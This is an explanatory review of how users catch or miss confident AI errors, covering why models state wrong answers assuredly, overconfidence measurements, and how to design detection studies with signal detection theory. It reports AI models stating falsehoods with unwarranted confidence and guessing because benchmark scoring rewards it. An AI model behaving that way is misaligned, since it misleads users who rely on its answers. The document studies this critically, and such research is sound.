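# How Users Catch or Miss Confident AI Errors, and What Missed Errors Do to Later Reliance

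## What a confident error is and how a reader comes to rely on it

A confident error is a wrong statement that an AI model makes with no sign that it may be wrong. Suppose a woman writing a pub quiz asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, and it replies, "The capital of Australia is Canberra." She then asks when the federal parliament moved there, and it replies, "The federal parliament moved to Canberra in 1913." The first reply is correct, but parliament actually moved in 1927; 1913 is when the city was named. Both replies are short and specific, and neither is hedged, so unless she already knows some Australian history, she cannot tell from the wording which one she needs to check.

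Researchers have studied how often people in her position notice the error, what makes them more likely to notice, and what happens to their decisions when they don't. Some of the evidence comes from tests of language models, and some comes from studies of pilots in automated cockpits that were done decades before chatbots existed.

The wording makes the error confident. "I think parliament moved in 1913, but check" is just as false, but it carries a hedge, a signal that this particular answer may be wrong. A standing notice under the chat window that the system can make mistakes doesn't count as a hedge, because it applies to every answer, including the one about Canberra. The more familiar term "hallucination" covers only some confident errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses it for plausible falsehoods, while other researchers reserve it for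 text that the model's sources do not support. A confident error can also be a figure that was right last year but is now out of date.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* gives many current examples of confident errors. The British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Most answers were accurate. But on September 15, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, two months after Andy Burnham had replaced him. On August 4, Gemini said 12,210 people had crossed to Britain in small boats in the first half of the year. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had subtracted July's arrivals (2,316) from the total up to August 1 (14,526). The subtraction was correct, but the result still included arrivals on August 1. Full Fact's chief executive,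 Chris Morris, said the problem was the chatbots' tone, which is equally assured whether an answer is right, out of date or about something that hasn't happened yet.

Invented academic references are now a poor test of current models, though they were the stock example of a chatbot error for years. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, not peer reviewed, in which researchers re-ran old prompts on 20 models and found that the newest almost never cite papers that don't exist. Fabricated references in published papers have still risen since 2023, probably because people use language models more, including older ones. An outdated benefit rate or a miscounted day would be a better error to test with today.

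### Why models word errors confidently

A language model first learns from a huge body of text which strings of words are likely, a stage called pretraining. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage produces errors even if the text contains none. They compare writing a valid sentence with an easier task, sorting valid sentences from erroneous ones, and derive the bound

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

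Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ ("is it valid") is how often the model's own probabilities missort a half-and-half mix of valid and erroneous sentences. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of plausible sentences that are valid and erroneous, and $\delta$ measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the training text. For birthdays, $|V|/|E|$ is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the training text gives the model no pattern to learn from, its sorting is close to chance, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ nears one half and the bound pushes err towards one. A related result covers facts that occur only once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays occur only once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

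That explains why a model makes the error but not why it fails to say "I don't know", which Kalai and colleagues attribute to how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with probability $p$ of being right therefore expects $p$ points from guessing and zero from abstaining, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever $p$ is above zero. Developers who tune their models to such benchmarks are training them to guess rather than admit ignorance. If each wrong answer lost a point, the expected score from a guess would be $p-(1-p)=2p-1$, which is positive only when the model is more likely right than wrong.

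Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that benchmarks AI models, adopted that penalty for AA-Omniscience, its test of factual recall. In the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results as of November 1, 2026, which model ranks first depends on the scoring. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the most right answers, 68%. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, is 46, so about 22 in every hundred answers were wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, and a "hallucination rate" of 11%, which together imply roughly 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones in a hundred. Fable leads Gemini by about nine points on accuracy alone, but gives more than four times as many wrong answers.

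The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model failed to get right, so Carbon's 11% does not mean that 11% of its answers are false. The benchmark also uses deliberately hard questions and counts wrong answers however they are worded, so it is a poor guide to how many confident errors an ordinary user meets in a day. The incentives are shifting somewhat, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now gives avoiding wrong answers a 5% weight in its overall index, against 10% for accuracy on the same test.

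Human preferences add to the problem. After pretraining, developers adjust a model towards answers that human raters prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so a fluent fabrication can be rated higher than an admission of ignorance. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to a small set of components inside the models that respond little to whether the answer is correct. Adjusting just the ten most influential components brought stated confidence much closer to actual accuracy.

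A model's ignorance and its assured tone are partly separate faults. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. Some errors are therefore unavoidable, but a model need not word them confidently. The same paper cites evidence that larger models have usable signals of their own uncertainty.

### How far stated confidence exceeds accuracy

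Researchers can ask a model to rate its confidence in each answer. A model is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six leading models 41 questions about financial documents, three times each. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90 or more, with a mean of 98.5, but 83% were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated. Among its answers with a confidence of 90 or more, the mean confidence was 94.5 and 95% were right.

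When Sánchez buried the evidence among irrelevant files, the six models gave a confidence of 80 or more for 72% of their wrong answers. That figure is uncertain because a check found that his automatic grader had marked some right answers wrong, and provisional corrected scoring lowers the share to about half. The test, run by a single author at a company, shows that current models still give wrong answers with high confidence, but it is too small to establish how often.

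Results differ on other tasks. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), models had to name the author of an anonymous text. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated 43% confidence on average and was right 5% of the time, whereas the Claude models were underconfident. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports larger gaps for some non-frontier models, which got less than a third of the questions right on a ten-choice exam but stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. Overconfidence varies by model and task, so a study or product that assumes it should measure it in the model in question.

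A chatbot's next version may not be more accurate. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026) describes an OpenAI safety report in which the October 29 update of the free ChatGPT model made more factual errors than the October 7 version on all six of the company's measures, though fewer than the August model. The chatbots Full Fact tested sometimes changed their answers from one day to the next. If a researcher records only "ChatGPT" as the system tested, without the version, the date and the saved answers, the result will be hard to interpret a month later.

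Users seldom see confidence numbers, but they could ask a chatbot how confident it is. Bittel reports in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* that Trent Cash, a psychologist who compared the confidence of people and chatbots, advises doing this. Cash reasons that low confidence is a good reason to distrust an answer, but high confidence is only weak evidence that the answer is right. In his study, an older Gemini model identified fewer than one of 20 sketches on average and afterwards estimated that it had got 14 right. People who did worse than they expected lowered their estimates.

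### Why readers accept the answer

People are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easy to read. In a 1999 experiment, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that stood out from the background or faded into it, and people more often called the legible ones true. Lisa Fazio and colleagues showed in 2015 that repeating a false statement makes it seem truer even to people who know the right answer. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, cite both experiments in a review of how people use AI advice, and note that right and wrong chatbot answers can be equally fluent and coherent. Neither experiment used chatbot prose, but the effect plausibly extends from legible print to polished paragraphs.

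Conversational habit also plays a part. People rarely ask whether a cooperative speaker is telling the truth unless something prompts them, a finding Blanchard and colleagues take from Clare and Levine's work on deception. This habit serves people well because most speakers mean what they say, and a person who is unsure tends to show it. Danny Oppenheimer, Cash's co-author, told Bittel that listeners take a furrowed brow or a slow reply as a warning, and that a chatbot gives few such cues. The quiz writer is also busy, and she came to get a quiz without planning to judge the chatbot.

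Reading a model's answer can also leave people surer than they should be. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, had participants answer yes-or-no reasoning questions, then showed some of them a model's answer and let them revise. Their accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 percentage points. But their overconfidence, about 4 points at the start, rose by 4.2 points, or by 7.6 when they also saw the model's stated confidence. This suggests that people gave the answers too much weight, even though the answers helped them. The models were GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.1, all now old, so the size of these effects may have changed.

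Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. Researchers described it in aviation long before language models. In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly a simulator that gave a false automated alert of an engine fire. Pilots shut the engine down even though the other engine instruments looked normal.

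The word "over" in that definition means that automation bias requires something for the advice to override. If the quiz writer has only the chatbot to go on, she is just accepting its answer when she takes its word for 1913. She shows automation bias if she prints 1913 despite having an open encyclopedia that gives 1927. A test of automation bias therefore needs either to show participants contrary evidence or to record what they believed before they saw the advice.

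### Doubting, verifying, acting

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish skepticism (doubting an answer), verification (checking it) and reliance (acting on it). Readers may doubt an answer because it looks implausible or contradicts something they know. They may also doubt it because of the type of content, for example if they have learned that chatbots are unreliable on dates. Readers can try to verify an answer by checking it against another source or working it out themselves, but the attempt may fail.

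Any of these can happen without the others. The quiz writer may doubt the 1913 date because it seems oddly early, but use it without checking. If her quiz league requires a source for every answer, she will look up Canberra too, even though she never doubted it. Or she may doubt the parliament's date and look it up, but mistake "1913" on a page about the city's founding for confirmation, so the error still goes into the quiz. A colleague who distrusts chatbots on principle might reject both answers without checking either, and lose the correct answer, Canberra, along with the wrong date.

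In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case, a passenger with money at stake relied on what the airline's chatbot told him about bereavement fares, although another page of the airline's website had the correct rule. The tribunal held the airline responsible. Sánchez, by contrast, describes catching an AI's errors. While he was preparing his paper, Claude Fable 5 gave him accurate tables of results along with false claims about how the study worked, and the tone of the two was not noticeably different. He spotted inconsistencies, checked the source documents and rejected the claims. He had designed the study himself, an advantage that few readers of a chatbot's answer have.

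If a test records only the final decision, researchers cannot tell which of these paths led to it. Whether the user shrugs or misreads the page, she enters 1913 in the quiz. But if she misread the page, a more noticeable warning could at best help by making her check again, and if she never opened the source, a better one would not help. Nearly all the studies that Blanchard and colleagues review measure reliance, and few measure doubt directly. The resulting mistake is to claim that a warning "made users more skeptical" after observing only that users accepted fewer answers.

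### Four outcomes

An answer is right or wrong, and the user accepts or rejects it.

| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Appropriate reliance: "Canberra" goes into the quiz | Underreliance: she drops "Canberra" |
| Answer is wrong | Overreliance: "1913" goes into the quiz | Appropriate rejection: she drops "1913" |

Overreliance is acting on an AI answer that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. Older work on automation calls much the same failures misuse and disuse. Overreliance and underreliance describe what the user did with the answer, regardless of how she felt about it, and neither implies that she was careless. Someone who accepts every answer from a usually reliable chatbot will sometimes overrely, and that may be a sensible use of her time for a pub quiz but not for a drug dose.

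Suppose a chatbot gives a hundred answers, ninety of them right. A user who accepts them all overrelies by accepting the ten wrong ones. If a warning led her to reject every answer, she would no longer overrely, but she would underrely by rejecting the ninety right ones. A study that reported only the fall in overreliance could make this warning look like a complete success. Anyone testing an intervention has to include right answers as well as wrong ones, and report what users did with each.

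## How to measure whether users catch errors

To find out whether users catch a model's errors, researchers show them a mix of right and wrong answers and record what they do with each. The researchers first have to decide where the wrong answers come from, what to compare them with, how common to make them, and how much to tell the users.

### Natural and seeded errors

A natural error is one the model made on its own, while a seeded error is one that researchers deliberately put in an answer so they know where it is. To test people like the quiz writer on natural errors, a researcher could let them question a live chatbot and wait for mistakes. To test them on a seeded error, the researcher could give them an answer that wrongly says parliament moved to Canberra in 1913.

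Waiting for a chatbot to make errors on its own takes a lot of questions. If it gets 2% of them wrong, 50 people asking 20 questions each will see about 20 errors, and someone has to check all 1,000 answers to find them. Natural errors may also cluster on hard questions, where users know less, so a low detection rate could reflect how hard the questions are more than how vigilant the users are. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, made up the output of an image-recognition model to avoid this problem, because the images a real model gets wrong may differ systematically from the ones it gets right.

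When researchers seed errors in a model's output, they may write errors that no model would make or that nobody could be expected to catch. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) faced the second problem in *EduPanel*. Their 12 participants, who had teaching experience, rated teaching videos with help from an AI model that scored each video from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The researchers moved 34 of the model's scores by at least two points, then discarded 8 as invalid. They kept an altered score only if a viewer could tell from the video alone that it was wrong and experts broadly agreed on the right score.

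That screening is sensible, but it leaves errors that are easier to catch than many real ones. In one video, the narrator placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. A seeded error of that kind would have failed the screening, so the experts' detection rate of 44% applies only to errors they could have caught without outside knowledge. Experts also caught larger errors more often, detecting 55% of the scores that were off by four points and 29% of those off by two. Because a detection rate depends on the errors as well as the users, a report that gives the rate without examples of the errors is hard to use.

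A good compromise is to collect natural errors and replay them. Gemini's figure for small-boat arrivals, which wrongly included one day in August, is a mistake few researchers would think to invent. Once researchers have saved such an answer and established the right figure, they can show every participant the same error in the model's own words. They should also set the rule for discarding bad items before they look at any participants' responses. Otherwise they may be tempted to call an error invalid because nobody caught it.

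### Pairing each error with a correct answer

Each wrong answer needs a correct version that is otherwise identical. For example, half the participants, chosen at random, read that Australia's parliament moved to Canberra in 1913, and the other half read the correct year, 1927. If more people flag the 1913 version, the date must be the reason.

The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that users flag as wrong, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct answers that they flag as wrong. A user who flagged every answer would score 100% on both. The experts in Dong and colleagues' study had a detection rate of 44% and a false alarm rate of 10%.

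The correct versions need as much checking as the wrong ones. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, inserted errors into an AI model's reasoning about moral scenarios. Before altering anything, they reviewed all 800 original passages for missing steps, contradictions and invented details, and had the model rewrite any that failed. Independent reviewers agreed on 96.6% of them. The researchers later checked a sample of 120 altered passages to make sure each contained the intended error and no other.

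### How many of the answers should be wrong

A test in which half the answers are wrong needs fewer participants, because each one judges many errors, but people search differently when there is more to find. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, measured the difference in a hospital. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. Cancers still made up only about 1% of what the radiologists read, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the images showed cancer, and missed only 12%. Their false alarm rate was also higher in the laboratory, at 27% compared with 20%, though that difference could be due to chance.

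The laboratory also differed from the clinic in that the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient was waiting. The researchers doubt that this explains the result, because motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic. Laboratory experiments that vary only how common the targets are, such as *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, also find that participants miss fewer targets as targets become more common.

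Matzen and colleagues found a similar effect for a model's errors, which participants were less likely to notice when the model was very accurate. Participants looked for a T among L-like shapes while a simulated model drew a box around whatever it had supposedly identified as a T. The researchers varied the model's accuracy from 50% to 95%. The effect may be larger or smaller when people read text rather than search images. Still, a test in which half of a chatbot's answers are wrong probably overstates how vigilant its users would be if it were wrong one time in fifty.

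When errors are rarer, each flag is also less likely to be correct. Suppose users flag 44% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If 500 of 1,000 answers are wrong, they will flag 220 wrong answers and 50 right ones, so about four flags in five are justified. If only 20 are wrong, they will flag about 9 wrong answers and 98 right ones, so more than nine flags in ten are false alarms. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports the same problem in automated tools that check citations. When 2% of references are invented, even the best tools catch one invented reference for every 6 to 10 flags. A company that plans to send each flagged answer to a human reviewer needs this calculation more than the detection rate. The calculation assumes that users flag the same percentages of wrong and right answers as errors become rarer, which the mammogram study gives reason to doubt.

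One affordable way to keep errors rare is to show many people one error each. If 300 participants each read 20 answers, one of which is wrong, the researchers get 300 judgments of wrong answers at a prevalence of 5%, enough to estimate the detection rate to within about six percentage points. The error should come at an unpredictable place in the second half, after participants have become used to correct answers. If there is money for a second group, researchers can show it the same items with half of them wrong and measure how much prevalence affects detection on this task.

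### What to tell participants

Participants in three studies were prompted to consider that the AI might be wrong, unlike the quiz writer, who wants ten questions by Thursday and has no one asking her whether the answers are correct. Park and colleagues asked every participant, "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?" Dong and colleagues told participants that the assistant could be wrong and that they should verify its scores, but not that some scores were deliberately false. Matzen and colleagues told participants that the model might not always be right.

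Asking people to look for errors measures what they can find when they try. Blanchard and colleagues point out that most chatbot users are busy with a task rather than checking for errors. Rates from prompted tests are therefore better read as an upper limit on how many errors the same people would notice unprompted.

The wording of the instruction also matters. Park and colleagues tested this by asking AI models to find the seeded errors under three prompts. Given the same general question as the human participants, the models flagged 31% of passages with a missing step and 20% of clean ones. When the prompt defined the types of error, they flagged 79% of the passages with a missing step and still 20% of the clean ones. When it told them to look specifically for missing steps, they flagged 90%, but also 50% of the clean passages. People may respond less strongly to wording, but studies that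 word the question differently may not measure the same thing.

One test can measure both unprompted and prompted detection. Participants first do a realistic task, such as writing a quiz, with a "report a problem" button on the screen that the researcher doesn't mention. After they hand in their work, the researcher shows them each AI answer again and asks whether it contains an error. Errors they flag only at this second stage are ones they could have caught but didn't look for. The researcher should tell participants which answers were false before they leave, since reading a false statement can make it seem truer later.

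### What to record

A study needs to record separately whether users flag an answer, check it and use it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires users to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Flags are evidence of whether users can tell the difference, and decisions are evidence of whether they act on it. Checking comes between the two, and software can log it. For example, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared how often people clicked links and searched the web after right and wrong answers.

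In the teaching-video study, experts failed to flag 56% of the seeded errors but rarely moved their own ratings towards the false scores. Each expert had already rated every video without the AI. Where the AI's score was a seeded error, they revised 21% of their ratings, and only 17% of those revisions moved towards the false score, or about 11 ratings out of 312. Dong and colleagues comment that the experts often recognised a bad score without revising their own. However, an expert who catches a bad score usually has no reason to revise, because their earlier rating may already be sound.

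Recording people's answers before they see the AI's also helps to separate reliance from coincidental agreement. If the quiz writer already knew that Canberra is the capital, her final answer will match the chatbot's even if she ignored it. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) therefore reports both an agreement fraction, which is how often people's decisions match the AI's advice, and a switch fraction, which is how often they adopt that advice after first disagreeing with it. But giving a first answer may make people think harder than they otherwise would. For data without first answers, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes comparing people who saw the AI's advice with a control group who did not. This comparison measures the advice's effect on the group but can't identify which individuals it influenced.

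Some participants answer without reading. In Matzen and colleagues' first experiment, 21 of 57 online workers clicked at random. Random clickers flag right and wrong answers equally often, so including them makes the group look less able to tell the two apart. Matzen and colleagues screened them out with a minimum task score and a few trials that told participants which button to press. Researchers should also set such exclusion rules in advance.

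### Sensitivity and response bias

Suppose one group of users flags 60% of wrong answers and 22% of right ones, while another flags 40% and 10%. The first group catches more errors, but that may only be because its members are more willing to flag any answer. Signal detection theory provides separate measures of how well users tell wrong answers from right ones and how willing they are to flag.

The theory assumes that each answer gives the reader some impression of wrongness, faint or strong. The strength of this impression follows a bell curve for correct answers and an overlapping bell curve, with the same width but a higher average, for wrong ones. The reader flags every answer whose impression exceeds a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. Response bias is the reader's general readiness to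 flag answers, which depends on the threshold.

Both can be worked out from the detection rate $H$ (for "hits") and the false alarm rate $F$:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H)+z(F)}{2}$$

The function $z$ converts a percentage into the point on a bell curve that has that percentage of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area is to the left of the middle, so $z(50\%)=0$. About 84% is to the left of the point one standard deviation above the middle, so $z(84\%)\approx 1$. By symmetry, $z(16\%)\approx -1$. In spreadsheets, this function is usually called NORM.S.INV.

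A user with a d′ of 0 flags right and wrong answers equally often. One who flags 84% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones has a d′ of 2. The bias measure $c$ is zero if the threshold lies halfway between the curves, positive if the user is reluctant to flag and negative if the user flags readily. The two groups above both have a d′ of about 1.0, so they are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The group that flags 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones catches fewer errors because it is more reluctant to flag, with a $c$ of about 0.77, compared with about 0.26 for the group that flags 60% and 22%.

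The mammogram figures show why both measures are useful. The radiologists' $c$ was about 0.2 in the clinic and about −0.3 in the laboratory, so they were more willing to report cancer in the laboratory, where it was common. Their d′ was also higher in the laboratory, at 1.8 compared with 1.4 in the clinic. The difference in d′ could be chance, because the clinical part included only 50 cancers and 50 normal cases, and Evans and colleagues explain the effect mainly by the shift in threshold.

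A common problem is that $z$ is infinite if users flag none or all of the answers of one kind. The usual remedy is to add half a flag to each count and one answer to each total before calculating the rates. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) instead uses A′, which doesn't assume bell curves and runs from 0.5 for no discrimination to 1 for perfect discrimination. Inconsistent terminology is also a common problem. In *Beyond AI advice*, a "hit" means accepting correct advice and a "false alarm" means overreliance. Switching between this convention and the one that counts a flagged error as a hit leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of $c$.

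### A worked example

Park and colleagues recruited 800 online workers in the United States and showed each of them an image, a short description of a situation, an AI model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the action described was morally wrong. Some reasoning chains had no inserted errors. In others, the researchers had removed a step that the verdict depended on (an omission), reversed a claim so that the chain conflicted with itself (a contradiction), or added a visual detail that was not in the image (a hallucination).

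Participants flagged 15.5% of the clean chains, 39.4% of those with omissions, 69.0% of those with contradictions and 66.3% of those with hallucinations. For omissions, $z(39.4\%)=-0.27$ and $z(15.5\%)=-1.02$, so sensitivity (d′) is about 0.75. The same calculation gives about 1.5 for contradictions and 1.4 for hallucinations. People were about half as sensitive to a missing step as to a false or conflicting one. This makes sense because a missing step leaves nothing on the page to object to. Park and colleagues add that some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention, in which case leaving it out was hardly an error.

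The participants were judging the reasoning, so a flag doesn't mean they rejected the verdict. People who missed an error trusted the model about as much as people who saw reasoning without errors. But the researchers sorted participants afterwards by what they had flagged, instead of assigning anyone to miss an error. Someone who already trusts AI models may read less carefully, so the trust could have caused the miss.

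### Does a confident tone hide errors?

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the chains by having GPT-4 add words such as "possibly" or "definitely" without changing their content. Participants flagged 50.4% of the hedged chains, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. The researchers conclude that a confident tone suppresses error detection.

However, these rates appear to pool clean and flawed chains. They average 46%, close to the 48% average across all four types of chain and well below the 58% for flawed chains alone. The paper's first version also suggests pooling. Its tone rates for chains with a correct verdict average 35%, the same as the average across all four types, while flawed chains alone average 46%.

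A pooled flag rate, which combines flawed and clean reasoning chains, can't show whether confident wording makes people worse at telling the two apart or only less willing to flag anything. Suppose that with neutral wording people flag 58% of flawed chains and 15.5% of clean ones. If confident wording only raised their threshold for flagging, they would flag about 50% and 11%, and their sensitivity (d′) would stay at 1.2. If it reduced their sensitivity and left false alarms unchanged, they would flag about 49% and 15.5%, and d′ would fall to 1.0. The pooled rate would be 40.5% in both cases.

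The first version of the paper also reports that confident wording lowered flagging for all three types of error, by up to ten points for omissions, but both explanations predict that. Distinguishing them requires comparing how often people flagged clean chains in each tone. If the tones were evenly distributed, only about 67 people saw a clean chain in a confident tone, so the gap between 11% and 15.5% amounts to three people. Telling those rates apart reliably would take roughly 900 people per group, or fewer people who each judged several chains.

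If confident wording only raises users' threshold for flagging an answer as wrong, a plainer style would make them catch more errors but also reject more correct answers. If it lowers their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell wrong answers from correct ones, a plainer style could help them catch more errors and reject fewer correct answers. The evidence on hedged wording is weaker still, because participants in the first version flagged hedged chains slightly less often than neutral ones.

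### How such tests mislead

The most common mistake is to test only wrong answers. If a warning raised the share of wrong answers that users flagged from 40% to 60%, and the share of right answers they flagged from 10% to 22%, such a test would show only the improvement in detection. Users would be no better at telling wrong answers from right ones, as measured by d′. The detection rate and d′ can even move in opposite directions, as they did for Park and colleagues' AI judges. Judges prompted to look for missing steps had the highest detection rate for omissions, 90%, but their d′ was 1.3, compared with 1.6 for judges given definitions of the types of error.

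Researchers also sometimes treat what people say about trust as a measure of what they do. In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Solans, 2022), people played a game with advice of varying accuracy. Accuracy affected how much they followed the advice, but it had less effect on the willingness to accept advice that they reported at the end. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people reported a more satisfying experience with an AI search tool even when their decisions were less accurate. In Park and colleagues' first version, trust correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation), so trust ratings may largely reflect whether participants liked the conclusion.

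Finally, the answer key may be open to dispute. Park and colleagues took the correct moral verdicts from a benchmark whose labels reflect what most annotators thought. Splitting the results by whether the model's verdict matched the label changes them considerably:

| Reasoning chain | Verdict matches label: flagged | d′ | Verdict contradicts label: flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | – | 27% | – |
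| Omission | 31% | 1.3 | 48% | 0.6 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 1.9 | 82% | 1.5 |
| Hallucination | 51% | 1.8 | 78% | 1.4 |

The study counts the 27% as false alarms because the reviewers had found no flaw in those chains. But if a verdict is wrong, the reasoning behind it probably contains an error too, and the participants who flagged that reasoning may have been right. If so, the d′ values in the right-hand column are too low. The 4% is also unreliable, since it represents about four people.

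Dong and colleagues had a similar difficulty. One researcher settled the correct scores after reading the AI's comments, and the experts' unaided ratings agreed only moderately. The team therefore repeated the analysis with four other answer keys, built from the experts' ratings alone. The experts' ability to tell seeded errors from correct scores hardly changed, but the benefit of the AI's help fell from 0.14 points of accuracy to between 0.05 and 0.10. Anyone whose questions lack undisputed answers can repeat their analysis in the same way, and can have people who haven't seen the AI's output settle the answer key.

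## How often non-specialists catch errors in facts, arithmetic, study and health

Published figures for how often non-specialists catch a model's errors range from about 15%, among people learning statistics, to more than 90%, among engineering students checking physics answers. The two studies tested people so differently that nobody can attribute the gap to the subject matter. A fair comparison of domains needs one test that covers several of them.

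### Five domains in one study

For *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected answers from 32 models to five kinds of question. The models had to add numbers of up to 100 digits, unscramble anagrams, name the largest city within a given distance of another, answer science questions from basic to graduate level, and transform information, for example by putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order. The researchers then asked people recruited online, most of them non-experts, to mark model answers as correct, incorrect or evasive, or to say they were unsure.

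The researchers' main measure was how often people marked a wrong answer as correct. They plotted it against difficulty, defined as the percentage of people expected to get the question wrong. They were looking for a safe range of easy questions, where the model rarely fails and people notice when it does. They found one only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, and they attribute both to how simple the answers are to check. Anyone can see that "fee" uses the letters of "efe", but a person needs a map and population figures to check which city is the largest within 27 km of Toronto.

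People could tell which questions were hard, and the models failed more often on those, but people were no better at catching errors there and still frequently accepted wrong answers. Futurism reported that participants misjudged answers between 10% and 40% of the time. "Misjudged" covers both missed errors and right answers marked as wrong, so the range can't be used as a detection rate.

These results are out of date. The newest models in the study, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, are from 2023, and the researchers excluded models that use external tools or elaborate reasoning, which most leading chatbots now use. One of their examples of a model error is the sum 3913 + 92, which would be an unlikely choice for a test today. In a companion document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues list dozens of similar failures in newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these are anecdotes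 and involve no new human judges.

One of the study's findings about models matters for every later test of people. The earliest models often dodged a question or produced text that nobody could take for an answer. As developers trained models to follow instructions, plausible wrong answers replaced many of these evasions, which had almost disappeared by GPT-4. Users therefore have to catch errors in many cases where an earlier model would have plainly failed to answer.

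### Facts

The quiz writer either knows the answer to her question about Canberra or has to look it up. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested people on facts of this kind. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also consult an AI model. Its advice was almost always wrong because the researchers had chosen details that online text rarely mentions. In most of the experiments, they replayed wrong answers they had saved beforehand.

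In an experiment with 843 people and no money at stake, participants without AI declined to answer 32% of the questions and were 28% accurate, while those who could ask the AI declined 2% and were 11% accurate. Some of those with access would evidently have answered correctly without it. In another experiment, access to the AI raised average confidence from about 30 to 76.

Paying people for accuracy helped a little. When participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, they asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, declined to answer 8% of the questions and got 16% right. When the researchers offered no money and displayed the advice automatically, as search engines now do with AI summaries, participants declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 7% right and got about 92% wrong, though they would have got many of those wrong without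 help.

Nobody flagged anything in these experiments, so they give no detection rate. They show why a test should let people say "I don't know". If the only options are "accept" and "reject", a participant who has no idea must guess, and the researchers can't tell that guess from a judgment. The experiments also don't measure how often users meet such errors. The AI advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, and stronger models, including GPT-5.5, got many of the same questions right when the researchers tested them.

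### Arithmetic and reasoning puzzles

People can check a puzzle by working it out, so we might expect them to catch more errors in puzzles. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers, across three experiments. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and hidden instructions made its answers right or wrong at random. People accepted the wrong answers 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*. Shaw and Nave use that term for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Marcoccia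 and colleagues note that participants who consulted the erring assistant became less accurate but more confident, and that neither incentives nor time pressure removed the pattern.

The 80% probably overstates the assistant's influence, because some people who agreed that the ball costs 10 cents would have given that answer anyway.

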